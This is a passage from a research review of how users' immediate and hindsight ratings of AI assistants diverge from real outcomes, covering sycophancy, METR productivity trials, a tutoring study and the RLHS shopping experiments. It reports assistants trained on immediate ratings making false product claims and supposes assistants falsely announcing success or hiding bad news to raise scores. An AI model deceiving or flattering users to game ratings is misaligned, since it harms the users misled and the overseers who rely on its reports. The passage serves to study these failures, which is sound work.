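Users evidently did not find these conversations unpleasant enough to vote against them. It is less certain that the distortion is why they liked them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody saw how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. They report that the pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

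Timing could explain part of the difference. The average approval rate for all conversations was about 74% in the last three months of 2024 and about 83% from June to October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common during 2025, especially after May. A group drawn mostly from the later months would therefore have an approval rate about three points above the overall 79.8%, even if the distortion had no effect on votes. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

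The grading adds some uncertainty too. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference for disempowerment in how people used Claude. In months when mental health conversations made up a larger share of the feedback data, a larger share of them had disempowerment potential (a correlation of .92). For software development the correlation was −.92. This is weak evidence, since two things that both rise over a year will correlate even if neither affects the other. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the correlation could be positive even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject, but less in some.

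### When users recognized the harm

The approval rates fell where users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or helped write, then returned to the conversation and said things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". They described arguments, rejection and being blocked.

The researchers used expressions of regret to identify many of these cases, so the study doesn't establish that people approve of advice when they get it and disapprove once they have tried it. Someone who has just told the assistant "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, and people who followed similar advice and were happy with the result would not have been in this group. An experiment in which the same people rate a chatbot before and after learning the outcome provides better evidence that ratings fall.

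False beliefs were the exception, as the approval rate for these conversations stayed above the overall rate. The signs here included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on the belief. Some people ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements about conspiracies, and most showed no regret. The selection method matters here too, because a user who thanks Claude for revealing the truth is already expressing approval.

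Even with that qualification, these cases show a limit on what people can report afterwards. The amnesic patient had no complaint about the toaster because he had forgotten the shock. A person who has ended a friendship over an imagined plot remembers both the conversation and the loss, but thinks Claude helped them escape a dangerous friend. Their memory of how they felt may be accurate, but they approve because they are wrong about what happened. Asking them again a month later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

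Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If a user sends the message, loses a friend and never reopens the chat, the original thumbs-up stays in place, and a developer who trains on that vote would teach the assistant to write more messages like that one.

### Testing a preference model

Developers usually train on a mixture of data, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They tested whether it would push an assistant toward or away from disempowering responses.

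The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user asking for a verdict or a decision, then kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which supported disempowerment. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N responses and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for what the preference model scores highly.

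Suppose half of the possible responses to a question are disempowering, and a preference model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick a disempowering response half the time, however large N is. If N is four and it always scores disempowering responses below the others, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, about 6% of the time. If it always scores them above the others, it will pick one about 94% of the time.

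Sharma and colleagues included models of both extreme kinds for comparison. Choosing among more responses with the standard preference model did not substantially change the rate of disempowerment, much as with the indifferent model. The standard model's scores did not show the strong preference that users' votes had seemed to show, but training on them would not remove the behavior either. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result gives little indication of how often this matters in ordinary conversations.

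The model scored the disempowering response higher in some cases, which the average does not show. Sharma and colleagues published four of these cases with their scores. The last column below converts each gap in scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response, assuming the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

| The user's situation | Score of disempowering response | Score of the alternative | Implied preference |
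|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, hungry and facing a deadline | 0.838 | −0.139 | 73% |
| Toddler having a tantrum | 1.246 | 0.559 | 67% |
| Daughter upset during a divorce | 1.852 | 1.226 | 65% |
| Unsure about confronting a roommate | 1.026 | 0.626 | 60% |

In the first case, the user has a report due at 5 p.m., has not eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both responses advise eating before going back to the report. The preferred response gives this advice as a series of orders, while the other asks which option sounds more manageable. Sharma and colleagues warn that their grader sometimes rated responses with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase such as "you know best". In such cases, the preference model's choice may reflect a difference in tone, with little difference in what the user will do next.

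Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. In later work, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. It wrote artificial training examples based on the situations where this happened most. In relationship guidance, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. With this approach, the developer has to decide what counts as sycophancy instead of relying on users' votes.

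That decision is difficult because people may want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a rival explanation for the high approval rates, which might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not regard deference as bad in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority. On this view, the hungry user with a deadline knows what they want, and their thumbs-up for clear orders records a preference they would still endorse the next day.

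Users who gave a thumbs-up because they wanted to defer to the AI should still be content with that choice after seeing the results, even if the advice worked out only moderately well, whereas users who just enjoyed the reassurance should become less satisfied as its effects wear off or its drawbacks appear. Votes cast during the conversation can't distinguish the two groups, because both press the same button before they see the results.

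## People judge a session after it has ended

Some services ask users to score a whole conversation once it is over. The score is remembered utility in the strict sense, like the ratings patients gave after a colonoscopy, because the user is looking back on a finished episode. Unlike someone who presses thumbs-up halfway through, this user knows how the conversation ended, but they usually don't know yet whether the advice works.

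### Scoring whole conversations and training on them

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) describes a study in which users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, rated each session from 1 to 5 when it ended, whether or not Alexa had done what they wanted. The researchers collected 1,042 of these ratings and trained a model to predict them. Its inputs included measurements from the last exchange as well as averages over the session, so the model could give the ending extra weight.

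Researchers can also have people rate every turn. According to *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), those who ask for a single score assume that the quality of a conversation is not the sum of the quality of its turns. Total utility is a sum of that kind, so a whole-conversation score is designed to measure something else.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues at Google (2024) present a method for training an assistant on such judgments. A judge compares two complete conversations that started from the same situation and picks one. They argue that judging turn by turn can mislead because the value of a turn, such as a clarifying question, depends on what follows. Similarly, a seller's high opening price looks like a mistake until the buyer agrees to a good price.

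The algorithm has to work out how much each reply contributed to the final verdict. It gives a reply the value

Q(x, y) = E[P(win)] − α × E[drift]

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. P(win) is the probability that the judge will prefer the finished conversation to one by a rival version of the assistant. Drift measures how far the assistant's replies depart from those of a fixed reference model, α sets the size of the penalty for drift, and E is the average over the ways the conversation could continue. No turn has a reward of its own. This method makes no assumption about how the judge combines the turns, whereas the partial-return model for robot clips assumes that raters add up the steps. If the judge follows the peak-end rule, the assistant will learn to produce conversations that rate well under that rule.

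Shani and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons in which Google's Gemini model played both teacher and student. A written constitution defined effective learning for the judge. Training on whole conversations worked clearly better than training on single turns. But a judge who reads two transcripts hasn't taken part in either conversation, so the judge's preference doesn't measure anyone's remembered utility. Users remember their own conversations, but they have normally had only one of the two being compared.

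Other researchers have since adapted direct preference optimization and KTO to several turns, as the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that such training was still uncommon in April 2026. Whole-session scores are easier to find in tests of assistants. For *MemUse* (2026), 29 people rated sessions with assistants that stored information from earlier conversations in different ways. Only 11 of them tended to favor the versions with a memory over one that worked from a summary.

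### Do endings and extreme moments count for more?

People give extra weight to the first and last items in a series. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* notes that the extra weight on the last items, called the recency effect, is stronger when people judge immediately. The effect would therefore be strongest in a survey that appears as the chat closes.

The most direct test with a chatbot is *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024). In this study, 257 people in the UK used the chatbot of an invented bank for three tasks, such as asking about an unknown transaction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that failed completely at the first, second or third task, or never failed. The failed task was always the same, and only its position changed. After every task, participants reported their mood and how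 far they trusted the chatbot with that task. At the end, they rated their overall trust in it.

Overall trust was lower the later the failure came. Yet after an early failure, people's mood and their trust in the chatbot for the next task recovered once it completed that task. The worst moment was about the same in all three groups, so the difference in overall trust is good evidence that the ending has its own effect.

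However, participants rated their trust in the chatbot. They said whether they could depend on it when they needed customer service, which is more a forecast than a memory of how the session felt. Someone who saw one failure and then two successes might also have concluded that the chatbot was getting better. The chatbot followed a script, so a conversation with a present-day assistant would go differently.

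Similarly, people often need several queries in a web search, and *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) reports that recent queries have a special influence on satisfaction with the whole search. Of the formulas that earlier researchers had compared, those that allowed for this effect matched users' satisfaction best. But people tend to stop searching when they have found what they need, so the last query may count for more simply because it worked.

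The same problem affects *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), in which 32 paid workers read 40 conversations where one person suggested films to another. Five workers judged each conversation, rating three of the replies and then the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than earlier turns did, and about 11% of the workers' comments mentioned success at the end.

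Workers called just over half of the conversations inefficient, meaning the recommender had not found a suitable film within the first three exchanges. They still rated 64% of these satisfactory overall. According to their comments, the extra turns did not matter much as long as the person got a good suggestion. This looks like duration neglect, but it is also sensible to judge a recommender by whether it eventually suggests a good film. The workers were also rating conversations they had not taken part in, so they had not sat through the failed suggestions themselves.

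*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides more useful evidence about extreme moments because the ratings came from the users themselves. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about their own problems. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply and then of the chatbot overall. Conversations with even one reply rated "poor" had substantially lower overall ratings. But those conversations may have had other weaknesses, and rating the replies first could have reminded people of the poor one.

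A good moment may work the same way. In *MemUse*, when an assistant worked a remembered detail naturally into the conversation, users' satisfaction scores were a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary) higher. Too few sessions contained several such moments to show whether satisfaction was higher after three than after one.

AI judges may combine turns differently from people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the safety of each exchange in mental health conversations, without showing it the rest of the conversation. The average of these ratings closely tracked the score for the full conversation. Because the ratings measured risk, this result is weak evidence about satisfaction, but a developer who replaces users with an AI judge might get a score closer to an average of the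 turns than to a peak-end score.

The evidence for today's assistants is thin. None of these studies recorded how users felt throughout a conversation with a current model and compared those feelings with the score they gave later. One randomized experiment supports the effect of endings, and only correlations support the effects of peaks and length.

### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

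People who look back on a session may also be judging how much it helped them. Two experiments let us check such judgments against a measured result.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the first between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

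The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 | −24% |
| Their estimate after the study | 80 | −20% |
| Measured time | 119 | +19% |

The uncertainty range for the measured slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but included no speedup. The programmers' estimate was therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Their estimate had changed by only four percentage points after months of experience.

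The measured times came from the programmers' own records of how long they had spent on each task. These records contradicted their overall impression, much as the patients' minute-by-minute reports differed from their later ratings. But the programmers had a harder question to answer, because nobody did the same task twice. To say how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. They misjudged the difference AI made, although they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about .6 between forecast and actual times.

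Becker and colleagues considered whether the programmers had accepted slower work because it was easier. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but the researchers found the evidence for this explanation unclear. If it is right, a programmer who gave the tool five stars could have accurately reported that the work was pleasant and still been wrong about how long it took.

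Newer tools have changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had taken part before (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new participants (range 15% less to 9% more).

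Both ranges include no effect, but the true saving was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

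Progress since then has been fast. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants used AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next.

People can still misjudge how much AI helps them when the benefit is real and large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or spending 67% less time on a task. The median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more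 on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR also knew of no other study that had compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, so the 2025 trial is the main evidence that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. The trial involved 16 people using tools that are now obsolete.

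### Pupils who practiced mathematics with a chatbot

In the second experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In four 90-minute sessions, some classes practiced mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, a version instructed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of solutions. The remaining classes practiced without AI, and all the pupils then took an exam without it.

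| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils relied on GPT Base to get through the exercises, which left them worse at solving problems on their own. Yet these pupils did not think that they had learned less or done worse on the exam than pupils without AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than those without AI, although the two groups' scores were about the same.

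These pupils' ratings at the end of the session would probably have hidden the harm, because they had just completed more exercises than they could have managed alone. But the ratings would not necessarily have favored the worse chatbot, since GPT Tutor led to both higher practice scores and better exam results than GPT Base. A developer comparing practice scores would have correctly chosen GPT Tutor over GPT Base, but would also have wrongly chosen GPT Base over no AI.

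Shani and colleagues' simulated lessons have the same weakness. A judge can decide from a transcript whether the teaching matches a definition of effective learning, but no student takes an exam afterward.

In both experiments, as in the colonoscopy study, people's later accounts differed from a separate record. But the programmers and pupils misjudged what AI had done for them, whereas the colonoscopy patients misjudged the total of what they had felt. Neither experiment recorded feelings from moment to moment, so neither can show whether people remembered the sessions as more pleasant than they were. The pupils may have remembered correctly that practice went smoothly and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

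A single score can contain both kinds of error. A user who gives a session five stars may be overlooking twenty tedious minutes, overestimating how much the assistant helped, or both, and remembering the session better would correct only the first error.

### What an assistant could gain from these scores

None of these studies trained an assistant on users' end-of-session scores, so we can only infer how such an assistant would behave. Suppose two assistants help someone change a flight. Assistant A solves the problem in three satisfactory turns. Assistant B spends four turns misunderstanding the request, then finds an unexpectedly cheap ticket and closes with warm congratulations. The numbers show how the user feels at each turn.

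| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling at each turn | 3, 3, 3 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 5, 4 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 0.8 |
| Peak-end average | 3 | 4.5 |

Training will favor B if users score sessions by the peak-end rule, and A if they score by the plain average. The pain and film experiments don't settle which rule is right, especially when good and bad moments mix.

Under the peak-end rule, the easiest way to raise a session's score would be to end it well. An assistant with three requests, one of them impossible, could do this harmlessly by dealing with the impossible one first, and the experiment with the bank's chatbot suggests that users would trust it more if it did. Less harmlessly, it could hold back its best suggestion until the end, or announce that everything is done when one part has failed. The false announcement would raise the score only if the user didn't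 check before rating, which is likely when the survey appears immediately.

One impressive moment, such as recalling a detail the user mentioned weeks ago, would also raise the assistant's score. After that, ordinary turns in the middle would hardly affect the score, so training would do little to improve them unless they changed how the conversation ended. One bad moment could lower the score as much as an impressive one raises it, so an assistant might avoid telling a user that their business plan has a serious flaw, even if hearing about it would have made the rest of the conversation more useful.

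Neither the average nor the peak-end score would penalize length in itself. If assistant A added four more turns that felt just as good, both would stay at 3. Total utility would instead rise from 9 to 21, which would reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation. To account for the user's time, a developer would have to consider what else the user could have done with it.

Users take length into account when something draws their attention to it, so a user with a train to catch may well give a slow assistant a lower rating. A developer could try to draw attention to length by displaying the session time next to the rating buttons. That might correct for users' neglect of time, but it wouldn't show them how long the job would have taken without the assistant. The programmers in METR's study had recorded their own hours and still believed that AI had made them faster.

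## Shoppers rate a chatbot before and after learning the outcome

A shopper who buys a television soon finds out whether it has the feature the shop's chatbot promised, whereas the programmers in METR's study couldn't check how much time AI had saved them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this shopping situation to compare an *immediate rating*, given when the interaction ends, with a *hindsight rating*, given after its consequences are known. They trained one assistant on each kind of judgment and then tested both on people.

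### The shopping task

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products of the same type, such as televisions or laptops. The customer has one absolute requirement, for example 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). The chatbot has a table of every product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. Some tables leave a feature unspecified, so the honest answer to a question about it is that the chatbot doesn't know. The customer then buys one product or nothing.

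Liang and colleagues score the result with a measure they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores

lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

so someone who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers in training. It read conversations with the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. In the hindsight version, it also decided what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement before choosing a shop. For each version, the researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train small assistants based on Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024).

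### How a false promise raises the rating

A customer who rates the service immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* as the utility that the customer expects, and the *hindsight value* as the utility expected by a separate model of the world:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model

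Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. EU(s, z) is the average utility of acting on z when s is true, and E is the average over the possible states. The assistant's words affect z in both formulas, because advice influences purchases. In the foresight value, the words also affect the beliefs that s is drawn from.

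Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. One assistant admits this, and the customer buys nothing. Another says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it, 95% sure that this is true. The customer then expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

| | Honest answer | False promise |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Nothing | Cheapest television |
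| Foresight value | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hindsight value | 0 | −1 |

An assistant trained on foresight values would learn to make the false promise. Training on hindsight values requires outcomes, but real ones take time, and letting people make bad purchases just to collect their ratings would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes and call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

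The world model that supplies the outcome does not read the conversation, so the assistant can't influence it. The world model may be wrong about a product, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't exploit them by making false promises. As a test, the researchers replaced the large world model with the assistant's own smaller and less accurate one. The resulting assistant still achieved positive utility, 0.12 compared with 0.18 with the large model.

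They also prove that seeing more of the future makes a comparison more accurate. If a rater sees N further steps, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step counts less than the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. To apply this to ratings, Liang and colleagues assume that raters add up the discounted rewards they have seen. The cold-water students did not add up their discomfort, so raters who judge a long outcome by its worst and last moments would benefit less from seeing all of it.

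### What the assistants learned

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B trained with either reinforcement learning with a reward model or direct preference optimization. Liang and colleagues rescaled the five-point ratings to run from −1 to 1, so 0.97 corresponds to 4.9 out of 5, and 0.41 to 3.8.

| Training method | Trained on | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate judgments | 0.97 | −0.71 |
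| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight judgments | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate judgments | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight judgments | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate judgments continued, ratings rose steadily while true utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers ended up with an unsuitable product. With hindsight judgments, ratings and utility rose together. The researchers found the same contrast with assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. A utility of 0.18 is still modest, because a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0.

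In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then measured how often an assistant trained on immediate judgments made false promises. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said the product had the required feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
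| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same product facts. The probabilities it gave to the answers showed that it still had much of the information after training, but its statements to customers depended less on that information.

The effects extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests that check whether a model makes up information, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate judgments averaged 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight judgments averaged 0.50.

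### Two hundred people rate the service twice

For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the assistant had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

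| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant's rating fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought, while the second's hardly changed. The same people rated before and after, so the drop can't come from differences between early and late raters, as it could with the Claude users who expressed regret.

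The immediate ratings of the two assistants differ by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, so people did not prefer the deceptive assistant but couldn't tell that it was worse. The simulated customers had given much higher ratings, with nearly perfect scores for assistants trained on immediate judgments. The human study is therefore strong evidence that immediate ratings miss this kind of harm, but weaker evidence that training on real people's ratings would have produced as much deception.

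Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each chose between two shops, and the majority agreed with the model every time. The model made the same purchase as people 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority in only 80% of all scenarios would still have about an 11% chance of agreeing in all ten.

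Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If an overly cautious chatbot had talked them out of buying a suitable television, they never found out. Hindsight ratings collected this way fall after false promises but not after missed opportunities, so an assistant trained on them could become too discouraging. When the researchers gave the simulated customer full information about the outcome, ratings matched utility more closely.

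### Which utility each number records

An immediate rating in this experiment depends heavily on predicted utility, because customers are pleased if they expect the television to have what they need. The rating also partly reflects perceived quality, since the simulated customer had to reserve the top score for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information". However, the customer could not check accuracy before buying.

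The hindsight rating is a remembered utility, but one based on new information. Participants may have remembered that the conversation was pleasant, but they lowered their ratings because they now knew the chatbot had misled them. The whole study took most people less than five minutes, so the passage of time doesn't explain the change.

True utility measures whether customers achieved a goal at a good price, but not how they felt. Someone who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8, even if its better sound gives them pleasure for years. Nobody in the study received a television, so the study did not measure experienced utility. It shows that ratings follow shoppers' goals more closely after they learn the outcome than before, in a task where the goal is a single feature that a product either has or lacks.

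### Bad forecasts without a deceptive adviser

People can also predict badly when nobody misleads them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. They then received one of the two at random.

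The researchers estimated how much each plan helped, adjusting for the skill of the people who used it. The majority preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of math questions and 56% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, so individual needs that differ from the majority's don't explain the mismatch. Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

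Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the helpfulness estimates are very noisy, and even a perfect forecaster would have scored well below 100%. The comparison between picked and rejected plans is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those estimates.

People preferred shorter plans, but on math questions length had no detectable relation to how much a plan helped. Some flaws became apparent only when people used the plans. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over a plan to find his "major films". Five people typed "biggest box office hit" into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page about *John Carter*.

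*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied eight participants' own conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A browser extension prompted them to rate a conversation when it ended and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

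This study comes closest of any here to measuring real hindsight, but it included only eight people. Of the five qualities rated, only trust changed significantly, and only barely (p = .045). Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that the participant had acted on the advice. The drop is in the same direction as in the shopping study, but the sample is too small to estimate how large it usually is.

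### Good advice that ends badly

Judging a decision in hindsight can be misleading, because a good decision can have a bad result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The students knew that 8% of patients die from the operation, and they rated the quality of the decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. This is *outcome bias*, judging a decision by a result that the decision-maker couldn't have foreseen.

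Two later studies also found the effect. In Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 692 people each saw only one version of the story, and the difference in ratings was larger than in the original experiment. It persisted even among those who said outcomes should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, ratings averaged 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

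Judging by outcomes is sometimes reasonable, however. Baron and Hershey note that a result can reveal what the decision-maker knew, which is especially useful when decision-makers are "motivated to deceive their evaluators". The shopping chatbot fits this description, since its table usually showed whether the television had the feature. An unsuitable purchase was therefore good evidence of bad advice. But if the table didn't specify the feature and the chatbot disclosed this, a customer who bought the television anyway and found it lacked the feature could unfairly blame the chatbot.

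Many assistants give advice on matters where luck plays a larger part, such as investments or medical treatment. If enough people rate the same kind of advice, some of the luck averages out. Suppose treatment A works for 90% of patients and treatment B for 80%, and patients rate the advice five stars if the treatment works and one star if it doesn't. The average is 4.6 for A and 4.2 for B, so training would correctly favor A, even though 10% of the patients advised to take it give that advice one star.

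Averaging doesn't help when the rating scale doesn't show how bad an outcome was. Suppose one investment gives everyone a modest gain, and they all rate the advice to buy it four stars. Another gives 95% of people a larger gain, and they rate the advice five stars, but it wipes out the savings of the other 5%, who rate it one star. The risky advice gets the higher average, 4.8 stars. Asking people how much the outcome mattered, as Whitfill and Slocum did with willingness to pay, would be more useful than asking more people for star ratings.

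AI judges may also show outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested language models that write down lessons for later sessions. The models chose between two tools, with records showing which was more reliable. When a model had written a lesson after the better tool failed by chance, a fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the lesson followed a success. Every session saw the same records, so the difference came from the lesson. The experiment tested lessons, not ratings, but it is a reason to check simulated raters for the same bias.

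*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) makes a related criticism of training on results. Standard methods reward two attempts equally if they end the same way, even if one was a lucky guess and the other a well-founded decision.

Students tend to rate a course more favorably if they got a good grade, and *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) uses the grades, which the university already has, to correct the ratings. A developer who simulates outcomes could make a similar correction, because the developer knows which outcome each rater saw. But removing the whole effect of the outcome would also remove the evidence that the chatbot lied. Simulating several outcomes of the same advice and averaging the ratings would be better, because this would reduce the influence of luck and still penalize false promises.

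### Training on outcomes that arrive later

Developers would not need simulation if they could train on what happened to users. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, points out that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Companies that do train on recorded behavior tend to use what is easy to count.

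Meta, for example, trained a model called AdLlama to write advertisements. According to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its reward model was trained on pairs of past advertisements with the same image but different text to predict which would get more clicks. Clicks are real behavior rather than a rater's guess, but they show what attracted people's attention. Viewers find out later whether the product was worth buying, which is the outcome that matters to them.

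*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward depends on whether a user returns or takes some action within a set period. This signal is delayed, but like ChatGPT's daily return figures, it doesn't show why people come back.

Research on agents comes closer to training on consequences. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has language models run a simulated business, where optimizing daily measures of success lowered profit over 90 days. To train an agent, the researchers restore the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and have the agent continue four times. Each continuation has the same history and future random events as an earlier reference run. This largely solves the problem of luck, because any difference in earnings between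 continuations must come from the agent's decisions.

A delayed reward can still leave the agent with little to learn from. If all four attempts fail, the reward doesn't show which decisions were better. The agent beat the reference run only 8.3% of the time before the researchers added advice on managing stock to its instructions. At that rate, four independent attempts would all fail about 71% of the time. With the advice, the success rate rose to 37.5%, which would reduce the chance of four failures to about 15%.

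Nobody can replay a user's life in this way. To judge advice about a job offer, a developer would need to know how the job turned out and what would have happened if the user had declined it. A simulator could estimate both, but its estimates would be much less certain than a fact such as a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over several stages, and that people may value the same outcome differently.

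## People talk to a companion-like AI every weekday for a month

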